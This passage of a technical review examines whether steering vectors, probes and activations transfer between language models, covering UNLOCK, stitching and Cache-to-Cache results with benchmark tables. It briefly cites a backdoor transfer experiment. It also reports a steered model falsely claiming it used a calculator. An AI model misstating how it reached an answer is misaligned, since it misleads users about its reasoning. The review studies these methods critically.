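The mathematics experiments are harder to dismiss as elaborate prompting, because every model gets the step-by-step prompt. The contrast here is between a base model and its post-trained version. Balasubramanian and colleagues computed directions and maps in two ways, from a few problems in the benchmark itself or from many problems in MATH. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen3 models solved on four mathematics benchmarks.

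| Model | AGIEval Math | DeepMind Math | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 52.3 | 71.3 | 27.5 | 19.7 |
| 4B base, direction from 14B, benchmark problems | 58.9 | 75.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 |
| 4B base, direction from 14B, MATH problems | 49.5 | 72.9 | 25.7 | 20.8 |
| 4B post-trained | 75.6 | 88.4 | 31.5 | 39.8 |
| 14B base | 61.1 | 78.8 | 34.7 | 29.0 |
| 14B base, direction from 4B, benchmark problems | 64.1 | 79.9 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
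| 14B base, direction from 4B, MATH problems | 71.3 | 82.4 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| 14B post-trained | 67.8 | 80.1 | 27.9 | 37.8 |

In the main result, steering raised the 14B model's score on AGIEval Math from 61.1% to 71.3% without training, compared with 67.8% for the post-trained 14B model. The gain is substantial, but the post-trained 14B model is a weak baseline because it did worse than the post-trained 4B model on all four benchmarks and worse than its own base model on Minerva Math. The post-trained 8B model scored lower still, with 64.0% on AGIEval Math.

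The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the opposite order in Qwen's own tests. The 8B model scores slightly higher than the 4B model on MATH-500, at 97.4% against 97.0% when the models think before answering and 87.4% against 84.8% when they don't. Something about the UNLOCK evaluation therefore seems to have lowered the larger post-trained models' scores.

One possible cause is the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Post-trained Qwen3 models by default write out their thinking before they answer, and a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no credit. The base models are less likely to reach the limit, at least on easier problems, since the 4B model averaged 1,200 tokens on MATH500. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Qwen's developers warn against this in thinking mode, in usage notes on Hugging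 Face and in FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Highlights*, because it can reduce performance and cause endless repetition. Balasubramanian and colleagues also left out the chat template, the formatting that post-trained models expect around a question.

None of this fully explains the ranking. The post-trained 4B model faced the same conditions and still solved 75.6% of AGIEval Math, so a token limit can account for the difference only if the 14B model reached it more often. The cause remains uncertain without figures for how many answers each model left unfinished. Rerunning the post-trained models with the recommended settings and a much higher limit would show whether the test conditions caused the ranking.

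There is also a practical objection. Anyone who transfers the direction from the 4B model must already have the post-trained 4B model, which is smaller than the steered 14B model and beats it on every benchmark except Minerva Math.

Across all four model families, directions from general instruction-tuned models raised 86 of 96 scores above the base model's. The ten declines include Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, which fell from 23.0% to 20.5%, and Gemma-3-4B on Minerva Math, which fell from 10.8% to 7.7%. Gemma-3 gained little overall. On AGIEval Math, the 12B model went from 33.1% to at most 33.7%, while its post-trained version reached 76.7%. The best problems for computing the direction also depended on the transfer, with benchmark problems usually working better from large models to small ones and MATH problems from small to large. A user would not know in advance which choice suits a new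 pair of models.

### Moved or elicited?

These results could mean that the direction carries part of the source's reasoning ability into the target, or that the target could already reason and the direction only makes it do so more reliably. Balasubramanian and colleagues favour the second reading, elicitation, and compare UNLOCK to prompting, which can only bring out a capability the model already has.

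The mathematics gains came on top of a step-by-step prompt, which is the best argument that the transfer does more than act as a prompt. The quality of the source also made some difference. A direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised the average score of Qwen2.5-14B on the four benchmarks from 40% to 44%, while one from DLER-R1-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, raised it to 47%. But DLER-R1-7B itself averages 65%, so most of its advantage did not transfer.

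The 1.5B model averages only 28%, well below the 14B model it was used to improve. This is hard to explain if UNLOCK transfers problem-solving ability. One chain-of-thought result is even harder to explain that way: Gemma-2-2B solves only 13.3% of GSM8K when asked to reason, yet a direction taken from it raised Gemma-2-9B from 3.0% to 60.1%. The 2B model could not have supplied an ability it barely had, but it could have supplied a signal to write out the steps, which the 9B model was able to use.

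The target's earlier learning matters much more. UNLOCK worked well with Qwen1.5, whose base models reason about as well as their chat versions when prompted, and badly with Gemma-2-2B, whose base model doesn't. Balasubramanian and colleagues tried to capture this by distinguishing atomic capabilities, which post-training hardly improves, from non-atomic ones, which it improves a lot. The distinction predicts their results only roughly, since mathematical reasoning counts as non-atomic in Qwen3 and still transfers. They concede the definitions are incomplete.

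Balasubramanian and colleagues also see support for elicitation in the fact that directions from small models help large models more than the reverse. They argue that a large model contains most of a small model's mechanisms, so a simple direction can activate them, while a small model may lack the mechanisms that a large model's direction would activate. Huang and colleagues likewise report that steering vectors for concepts transfer from weaker models to stronger ones. But the asymmetry is less regular than Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest. The table gives the average gain in points across GSM8K, MATH and SVAMP, calculated from their individual results.

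| Pair | Small to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 7B and 14B | 31.2 | 28.4 |
| OLMo-2, 1B and 7B | 24.9 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2, 7B and 13B | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 44.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | −0.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3, 4B and 8B | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Small-to-large transfer gained more than large-to-small in four pairs and less in two. In Qwen1.5 the difference is only about three points (the reported large-to-small gain of 25.0 doesn't match the individual scores). Most of the variation seems to come from the target models. Qwen2.5-7B gained nothing because it often reasons step by step anyway, and Gemma-2-2B gained little from either the steering direction or the prompt. A fair test of small-to-large against large-to-small transfer would keep the target fixed and change the source. The only such comparison within a single family is OLMo-2-7B, where the 1B source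 beat the 13B source on all three datasets. But the two transfers used different settings, including a steering strength on GSM8K of 0.5 for the small source and 0.1 for the large one. In a comparison between families, the larger source mostly did better. Gemma-2-9B scored higher on GSM8K and SVAMP with a steering direction from Qwen1.5-14B than with one from Qwen1.5-7B, and lower only on MATH.

Steered models mostly begin their answers with a few standard openings, such as "To solve the" or "Step 1:", while base models begin in many different ways. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK narrows the model's output towards lines of reasoning it could already produce. Steered models also repeat themselves less, and the smaller ones follow the required answer format more often, which raises their scores without improving their mathematics. In one published example of improved reasoning,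 the steered model had to find a fourth root to the nearest whole number. It gave the right answer after claiming to have used a calculator, which it did not have.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze all of a model's weights and trained only one added vector per layer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, these vectors raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 14.3% to 42.9%, while training all the weights raised it to 43.8%. Such small vectors could hardly contain a complete method for solving problems, so this model's existing weights must already have been capable of most of what reinforcement learning added.

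Sinii and colleagues then trained a vector at the last layer alone, which reached 29.4%. A vector there can only change the scores of the next token, because the model has finished its processing. The trained vector's largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word. When they started each answer with "To" without using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points. That one word produced about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain, and more than a third of the gain from full training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the corresponding word was "Step", with a smaller effect. The same test would be easy to run on UNLOCK, whose steered models tend to begin their answers almost identically, but Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report it.

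Vectors at earlier layers affected more than the opening. Most reached between 35% and 40% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the one at the second-to-last layer also made words and symbols that continue a calculation more likely. When the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so the trained vectors were not a single direction passed along the network. A capability may therefore have useful directions at many layers that work in different ways.

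Sinii and colleagues also copied vectors between models of the same family and size, without fitting a map. This can work because the models were trained from the same base model, and that further training left their coordinates largely intact. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Recipient | Donor | No vectors | Donor's vectors | Own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
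| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Base | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Instruct | 0.5 | 9.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Math | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Math | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Base | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 |

Thirteen of the 14 swaps helped at least slightly, but the Llama result depends on the chat template. With the template used for the base model, the copied vectors raised the Instruct model's score from 3.3% to 17.0%. With a different template, they made almost no difference: the model scored 11.8% without them and 11.7% with them. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from compensating for an unsuitable template.

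### Moving knowledge between model sizes

Reasoning may be unusually easy to elicit, because a model can often do in several steps what it can't do in one. But writing more won't give a model a fact it never learned, so some researchers have tried to move knowledge from large models into the weights of smaller ones. *Neural Incompatibility* (2025) argues that this fails without alignment, because models of different sizes organise their weights differently.

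Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Neural Incompatibility*, instead use activations to guide the training of the smaller model. Their method, SemAlign, selects as many of the source's layers as the target has, based on how strongly each layer affects the task, and pairs them in order. To translate an activation, it uses the vocabulary that both models share. Each token has a vector sᵢ in the source's activation space and a vector tᵢ in the target's, which SemAlign computes from the models' output matrices. The translated activation is, in simplified form,

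Σ cos(h, sᵢ) tᵢ.

An activation that resembles the source's vector for "Paris" therefore becomes one that points partly towards the target's vector for "Paris". SemAlign then trains the target one layer at a time, adjusting each layer so that its changes to different tokens relate to one another as the translated activations imply. It also trains the target to match the source's next-token probabilities. The conference version, *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026), describes a different training objective for the layers but keeps the general approach.

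The 2025 experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target and the 13B version as the source. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the target rose from 44.2% to 50.3%, close to the source's 52.9%. The target may have gained knowledge it lacked, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Much of the gain may come from matching another model's output probabilities, which is ordinary distillation. SemAlign also trains on separate examples from the same benchmarks. The main comparison includes no model trained on those examples without the source, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from practice with the questions' format.

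Results with specialised sources were much weaker. CodeLlama-13B-Python solves 47.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, against 18.8% for the general 13B source. Gu and colleagues raised the 7B target from 14.1% to 20.1% with the programming model and to 17.3% with the general one. The programming model's lead of nearly 29 points therefore gave the target less than three extra points. They attribute the remaining gap to the short training, which cannot reproduce the source's specialisation. Even with access to the target's weights, the method transferred little of the source's programming skill.

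### What evidence would show that an ability was installed?

A convincing test would start with an ability that the target could not have learned. Researchers could invent a cipher, a small language or a set of facts, and train only the source on it. They would then fit the map on ordinary text, move the pattern and test the target on examples that the source never saw in training, such as new messages in the cipher, so that the target could not succeed by repeating memorised answers.

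In the closest test so far, Wang and colleagues' adapters for invented facts hardly helped the recipient models. A fixed steering vector is more limited than an adapter, because the target's own weights must still do all the computation that depends on the question. The vector might transfer a single fact or preference, but it seems unable to transfer a whole new procedure unless the target already has the component skills. In that case, it is hard to say whether the procedure was installed or elicited, because a new combination of old skills is partly both.

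For natural abilities such as mathematics, researchers can't be sure what the target has learned, so they would need to try hard to elicit the ability without the source, using varied prompts, worked examples, a fixed opening such as "To", and a direction computed from the target's own activations. They should also sample many answers to each problem. If the untouched model occasionally solves the same problems as the steered one, steering has probably made a rare success more common. The case that steering transferred the ability is much stronger if the steered model regularly solves problems that the untouched model never solves in thousands of attempts, and random directions of equal strength don't do the same.

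## Can one network use another's intermediate states directly?

A steering vector is the same for every input, so it can transfer a tendency but not the result of a particular computation. The activation a model computes for one question contains information about that question. If a second model could continue from that activation, the first could do part of the computation and pass on the result without converting it to text. Oozeer and colleagues' backdoor experiment did something like this at a single token. Other researchers have joined halves of separate networks or passed activations between complete language models as they ran.

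### Joining two half-networks

Model stitching began with image classifiers. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, used it to test whether two networks' representations are equivalent. They cut both networks in two and put a connecting layer between the first half of one and the second half of the other. If A₁ is the first half of the source and B₂ the second half of the target, the stitched network computes

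B₂(T(A₁(x))),

where T is the connecting layer. Both halves stay frozen. Training adjusts only T, using labelled images, to make the stitched network classify as accurately as possible. Researchers usually restrict T to an affine map, because a more powerful layer could learn to solve the task by itself. In a convolutional network, which keeps a list of numbers for each position in the image, T applies the same affine map at every position.

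Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, revived model stitching to test whether successful networks all learn roughly the same representations (the "Anna Karenina" scenario) or can differ widely inside, like snowflakes. They found that networks produced by ordinary training can typically be stitched to one another, which favours the "Anna Karenina" scenario if stitching measures what they took it to measure.

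There are two common ways to train T. Task loss matching, the method just described, optimises T for correct labels. Direct matching minimises the distance between T(A₁(x)) and B's own activation for x, without using the labels. This is the same regression that researchers use to map steering vectors and probes.

### Anchors instead of a connecting layer

Stitching needs a new connecting layer for every pair of networks. Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoided this by changing what the later layers read. They chose a set of shared examples, called anchors, and replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to the anchors' activations:

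r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k))),

where h(x) is the activation for input x, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. A decoder, the part of a network that turns activations into an output, can learn to read these lists of similarities from one network. The same decoder should then work on another network that uses the same anchors, without further training.

The toy networks A and B, which hold the same two word counts in opposite orders, show why. If one anchor is a review with one favourable word and the other is a review with one unfavourable word, their activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in B. A review with three favourable and four unfavourable words gives (3, 4) in A and (4, 3) in B. Its cosines with the two anchors are 0.6 and 0.8 in both networks. The cosines are also the same in the rotated network C, because rotation preserves angles.

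However, cosines discard length. A review with six favourable and eight unfavourable words also gives 0.6 and 0.8, although its score is −2 instead of −1. Cosines also change when a single coordinate is stretched. If B doubled its count of unfavourable words, the first review would give (8, 3) and cosines of about 0.35 and 0.94. Relative representations therefore agree only approximately between real networks.

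The other drawback of relative representations is that a decoder has to be trained on them, because the later layers of an existing model expect ordinary activations. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca et al., 2023) therefore uses the anchors as paired examples and fits a map directly between the original spaces, with closed-form methods such as least squares and Procrustes. In the example, the two anchors are enough to determine the swap, which turns (3, 4) into (4, 3). B's own later layers can read the result, and its length is preserved.

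All of this work predates 2025 and is best read as history. It covered image classifiers, autoencoders and fairly small text encoders. In one demonstration, Moschella and colleagues joined two autoencoders trained on the same handwritten digits from different random initialisations, which is about as favourable a case as one could choose.

### When stitching works for the wrong reasons

Task loss matching trains the connecting layer only to make the output right. In the toy networks, A's activation (3, 1) should become (1, 3) in B. A map that reverses both signs gives (−3, −1) instead. Because B subtracts its first number from its second, it still returns a score of 2. This map gives the right score for every review, but nearly every activation it passes to B is one that B would never compute, because B's neurons count words and never produce a negative number.

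Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign of a problem in real networks in *Model Stitching*. They found that a source layer could be stitched to all the target layers at earlier relative depths, though they had expected each layer to be compatible with a few neighbours at most.

In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2025) turned this observation into a test. They trained ten copies of a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and ten of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer in the same position in another copy. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method picked the right layer. Direct matching appears twice, scored once by the accuracy of the stitched network and once by the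 remaining distance between the activations.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two copies, ResNet-18 | Two copies, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

Guessing would score 12.5% for the eight layers of ResNet-18 and 8.3% for the twelve of the transformer. Task loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself, which makes no sense for a measure of similarity. In one ResNet-18, feeding the last layer's output back in after the first layer did not reduce accuracy, but using the first layer's output in place of the last layer's kept only 40%.

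Balogh and Jelasity investigated how this was possible by training a detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's normal activations from those produced by unrelated images. For the last-to-first stitch, the detector separated stitched activations from normal ones completely, with an AUC of 1.00. Most other stitches between distant layers gave similar results. Even some layers stitched to themselves ended up with abnormal activations, although training started from a map that left the activations unchanged. Training moved the connecting layer away from this perfect match because a different input to the later layers gave slightly better accuracy.

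Direct matching, by contrast, produced activations that the detector flagged as abnormal only when the stitched network's accuracy was low. Balogh and Jelasity also degraded activations by discarding some of their dimensions. The accuracy of direct matching fell along with the accuracy of probes on the degraded activations, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. However, direct matching did little better than guessing at finding corresponding layers in two transformers, the type of network used for language models.

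The more fundamental objection is that two networks can be stitched even if they have learned different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise the digit when the colour was random, and another to recognise the colour. They then trained the connecting layer on images in which every digit had its own colour, so either cue gave the right answer. At every layer they tried, stitching the colour network into the digit network gave higher accuracy than the digit network had alone.

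Smith and colleagues then removed the digits from the source network's training data, because the colour network could still have carried some information about shape. The source learned from plain patches of colour and the target from grey digits, and the connecting layer learned to send each colour to one of the ten classes. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the target on its own digits. Next they replaced the source network with ten random vectors, adding noise around each to get 6,000 examples per class. A connecting layer trained to feed these into the digit network also worked. With a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, clustered noise failed at the first two connection points but reached 97% to 100% accuracy at the other four, compared with the network's 76% on real photographs.

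These tests differ from ordinary stitching because the stitched network no longer does the task that the target learned, but they make the explanation fairly clear. If the source's activations form well-separated clusters, an affine map can send each cluster to a region that the target assigns to the desired class, whatever the clusters represent. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely, so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. They also stitched a network to itself so that it classified 7s as 8s and shifted the other digits in the same way, which worked especially well at later layers. Successful stitching of classifiers is therefore poor evidence that networks converge on a shared representation of the world.

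This objection also applies in part to direct matching. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a source network on photographs that each contained a coloured pixel revealing the class. The network learned to depend on the pixel and did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. They then stitched it into a normal target network, using photographs with the pixel so that both networks had the cues they needed. When they joined the networks at later layers, the stitched network's predictions closely matched the target's, whether they trained the connection on labels, on the target's predictions or by direct matching.

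Their remedy is to check what the source ignores:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until the source's activation is almost the same as for the original image.
2. Train the connecting layer on these altered images, with the target's own response to them as the goal.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

The source responds nearly identically to an altered image and its original. If the target relies on the same features, it will also respond similarly to both, and the connecting layer will learn roughly what it would have learned from the originals. But if the source relies on only one pixel, the altered image need not resemble a cat or a lorry in any other way, and the target's response to it will be of little use. With altered images, agreement between the pixel network and the normal one quickly fell to chance, while agreement between two normal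 networks with different random starts fell much less. The method needs a training goal that comes from the target, because altered images keep their original labels and training on those labels would hide the difference. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check it against.

Stitching can still answer the narrower question of whether the target's later layers can do a particular task using the source's intermediate states, which may be all an engineer needs. Balogh and Jelasity add that task loss matching remains useful as evidence of dissimilarity, because it succeeds so easily that a failure is informative. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, because a failure may only mean that training did not find a good map. A connection trained on one set of labels is weak evidence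 either way about whether internal states can be reused across many tasks, because it may have learned little more than where to put each class in the target's representation space.

### Passing states between running language models

Language models that work together usually exchange text. The sender has to write its message one token at a time, and whatever it does not put into words is lost. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) pause the receiving model at an intermediate layer, combine its activation with one from the sender (for instance, by adding the two), and let the receiver continue. They report a 27% improvement over exchanging text on the best of several datasets, with less than a quarter of the computation. Their basic method has no trained parameters, so it relies on the two models' coordinates already agreeing to some extent.

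Cache-to-Cache, which Fu, Min and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, trains a network to connect two language models through their KV caches. A transformer's KV cache holds the key and value vectors that each attention layer computes for every token and reuses when processing later tokens. Both models first process the question. The trained network then translates the sender's cache and merges it with the receiver's, and learned gates determine which of the receiver's layers use the result. The receiver generates its answer with the merged cache. The 2025 preprint reports average accuracy 8.5% to 10.5% higher than that of the individual models. Compared with exchanging text, the method was about 3% to 5% more accurate and twice as fast, mostly because the sender didn't have to write anything.

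Training keeps both language models frozen and adjusts only the connection between them to make the receiver's output more accurate. This is close to task loss matching, so the gains do not show that the two models' caches were already similar. For communication, that similarity matters much less than whether the receiver uses what the sender computed about the particular question. One way to test this is to give the receiver the sender's cache from a different question and see whether the gain disappears.

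Zhang and Xin (June 2026) include that kind of control in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They sent activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two small models with the same tokenizer. The task was to answer questions that require combining several facts from a passage, and both models read the passage and the question. A linear map translated activations from two thirds of the way through the smaller model into the larger model's space at the same relative depth.

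The map was good by the usual measures. With activations scaled to length one, the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own, and an R-squared of 0.88. The table shows the results when Zhang and Xin used the translated activations. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right word or phrase. The last column gives the change from no intervention, with a 95% confidence interval.

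| What Pythia-410M received | Correct answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | – |
| Text from Pythia-160M in place of the passage | 8.3% | −0.5 (−4.3 to 3.3) |
| Translated activations, added at strength 0.01 | 9.3% | 0.4 (−0.4 to 1.3) |
| Translated activations, blended in at strength 0.30 | 4.9% | −4.0 (−5.5 to −2.4) |
| Translated activations as replacements | 0.3% | −8.6 (−10.2 to −7.0) |
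| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% | −8.1 (−9.7 to −6.6) |
| Translated activations from a different question | 0.5% | −8.6 (−10.4 to −7.0) |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% | −8.8 (−10.5 to −7.2) |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% | 0.0 |

Replacing the larger model's activations with the map's output almost completely destroyed the model's ability to answer. This was partly because the map had learned from activations of length one, so its output had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the larger model's activations. But correcting the length recovered only half a point. Reinserting the model's own activations changed nothing, so the replacement software did not cause the failure. Zhang and Xin conclude that a close match does not make a state usable, and that the connection should be trained for its effect on the receiver, as it is in Cache-to-Cache.

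The experiment is weaker evidence about whether activations can carry useful information. Both models were very weak at the task, and the larger one had already read the passage, so the smaller one had little information to add. The smaller model's text did not help either. The only condition with a positive average added the activations at a strength of 0.01, which is close to adding nothing. The final experiment did not test any strengths between 0.01 and 0.30. A fairer test would use a stronger sender with access to information that the receiver lacks.

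The damage from replacement is the firmer finding, and the control with a different question helps explain it. Activations from the right question led to 0.8% correct answers and those from the wrong question to 0.5%, a difference of about one answer in 400. This difference is too small to support Zhang and Xin's conclusion that the translated states still carry some information about their own question. A high cosine similarity can come largely from components that all activations share, and the small remainder may contain the details needed to answer.

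Other maps have done less damage. When Chen and colleagues mapped a model's states into another model's space and back, its text prediction got only modestly worse, but this is an easier test because the information came from the model itself. Oozeer and colleagues' replacements also worked, but only at a single token and with a map fitted on the backdoor data. A general map that lets one language model continue from another's complete state would be a much stronger result than either.

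### Exchanging compressed concepts

Two networks might communicate more easily if each first compressed what it had learned into a few numbers. Guo, Chen and colleagues built an image classifier, CATS Net, on this principle in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (2026). It takes an image and a concept vector of 20 numbers, and outputs yes or no for whether the image belongs to that concept. The vector that networks exchange therefore describes a category, such as apples, rather than a network's state for one image.

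CATS Net has two modules. One turns the concept vector into a list of gates between 0 and 1. The other classifies the image, multiplying its activations at each layer by the gates, number by number. With gates of (1, 0, 0.5, 0), for example, the activation (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (1, 0, 1.5, 0). The concept vector therefore determines which features of the image count. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights with the concept vectors fixed and adjusting the concept vectors with the weights fixed. On ImageNet, accuracy for the 1,000 categories ranged from 86% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%.

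To test communication, Guo and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs. A teacher network learned all 100 and a student learned 99. The two trained separately, so their concept vectors had no common format, although the distances between concepts were somewhat alike in the two networks (a rank correlation of 0.35). The researchers created the common format afterwards:

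1. They trained further concept vectors for the teacher with its weights frozen, until each category had 97 slightly different ones.
2. They trained a translation network to turn the teacher's vectors for the 99 shared categories into the student's vectors for the same categories.
3. They translated the teacher's vector for the remaining category and gave it to the student, without changing the student's weights.

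They repeated this 100 times, holding out a different category each time. With the translated vector, the student's yes-or-no answers about the new category were right 72.9% of the time on average. A translation network with more than two million weights could easily have memorised its 99 distinct targets, so success on a hundredth category is evidence that the two sets of concepts share some structure. It is less clear how much of the new concept was transferred. A student that used its own vector for pears to look for apples might also do better than chance, so the nearest known category's vector would be a natural baseline.

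The figure of 99 also understates what the student knew at the outset. Teacher and student both received their images through ResNet50, a network that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and only the modules above it learned separately. The student probably already had features suited to recognising apples, and the teacher's message only had to select them. The reasoning experiments have the same ambiguity.

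Guo and colleagues trained another CATS Net without a teacher, again on 99 categories, using fixed concept vectors derived from word embeddings of the category names. Given the vector for the hundredth name, this network was right 74.7% of the time, slightly more often than the student with a translated vector. It needed no translation network because all the concept vectors came from the same set of word embeddings, so they shared a common format before training began.

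## When does a transferred pattern keep its function?

Zhang and Xin's experiment showed that a close geometric match doesn't guarantee functional transfer. A close match might still make it more likely, in which case researchers could use R-squared to choose between maps before running behavioural tests.

### Does a better fit predict a better transfer?

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, tested this by translating the activations of five teacher models into the spaces of four smaller student models, giving 20 pairings. The teachers were Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Granite-8B, which is specialised for code. The students were Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). Armstrong et al. used ridge regression on final-token activations, scaled to length one, to fit separate affine maps for GSM8K and for TruthfulQA,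 which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

They then took the questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student did not. While the student wrote its answer, they replaced its activation h at one layer with

h_new = (1 − α)h + α‖h‖t,

where t is the teacher's translated activation for the same question. With α = 1 the teacher's direction replaces the student's completely. Armstrong and colleagues tried four layers in each model and eight values of α, which makes 128 settings per pairing, and reported the best one. On TruthfulQA it corrected between 14.0% and 50.0% of the student's errors, depending on the pairing, with an average of 25.2%. On GSM8K the range was 8.5% to 43.3% and the average 25.5%.

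The correlation between a map's R-squared and its correction rate was −0.07. This is weak evidence for Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that getting the direction right matters more than explaining the variance, though the conclusion may be true. The best R-squared for every pairing was between about 0.62 and 0.68, so there was little variation in fit that could have affected behaviour. Even with 20 independent pairings, the 95% interval around the correlation would run from about −0.50 to 0.38, and these pairings are not independent because they share models.

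The correction rates are also hard to interpret. Picking the best of 128 settings favours lucky ones. The student had answered all of these questions wrongly, so changing its answers at random could only raise the score. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many correct answers the same intervention would have made wrong, or how many errors a random vector would have corrected. However, a TruthfulQA answer counted only if it contained a reference answer word for word, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

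Their most striking result is about maps moved between domains. The table gives the average R-squared over the 20 pairings, using representations from three quarters of the way through each model's layers.

| Map | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, fitted on the same set | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Rotation, fitted on the same set | −0.56 | −1.29 |
| Ridge, fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.27 | −0.22 |
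| Ridge, fitted on the other set | −1.73 | −3.83 |

For every pairing, the map did far worse than guessing the mean, whether it was fitted on verbal questions and tested on mathematical ones or the reverse. Armstrong and colleagues infer that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of prompt have different average activations. If the actual values are 9, 10 and 11 and a map predicts 7, 8 and 9, it gets the differences between values exactly right but has an R-squared of −5. Perpendicular subspaces would cause a milder failure. A ridge map that had learned nothing about the directions used in arithmetic would return nearly the same activation for every problem, so its R-squared would be near zero, apart from any error in the average. Subtracting each domain's mean before scoring would distinguish the two explanations.

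An error in the average greatly affects a method that replaces whole activations, but it doesn't affect a steering vector because the offset cancels. Armstrong and colleagues also tested the mismatched maps only for fit, so it is unknown whether those maps would correct fewer answers, and a correlation of −0.07 gives no reason to assume they would.

Most of Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred through rotations almost undamaged, despite the rotations' negative R-squared scores. These scores can be negative because a rotation can't shrink an uncertain prediction towards the mean. For a single number with equal variance in both models and a correlation of r, an unshrunk prediction has an R-squared of 2r − 1, which is negative whenever r is below 0.5.

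### Probes transfer better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether the direction that best detects a concept is the one that best changes it. Within each model, they compared a family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance of activations within each class. When λ is very large, w_λ is the mean difference. When λ is small, w_λ gives little weight to directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot. Suppose Δμ = (2, 1) and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. With λ = 0 the direction is (0.5, 4), which relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because it is the more dependable sign of the concept. With λ = 100 it is close to (2, 1) again.

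Stronger steering has more effect but also does more damage, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same fixed amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best probes had λ close to the average variance within a class. Their AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were much closer to the mean difference, with λ at least ten times larger. Across ten layers of each model, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

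A direction that detects a property well can still steer a model weakly. For truthfulness, a near-optimal probe direction steered the models only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, it steered 22% to 54% as strongly when the same texts were used for probing and steering. Using different texts had inflated this to 76% to 100%. Conversely, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness barely distinguishes true answers from false ones, with an AUC of 0.60, but still steers the model.

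The next table shows how well probes and mean differences worked after Sadeghi and Becker moved them between the models, using a separate transfer rule for each. "Kept" is performance after transfer as a share of the target model's own, counting only performance above chance for probes. R-squared measures how well the map fits texts about the concept.

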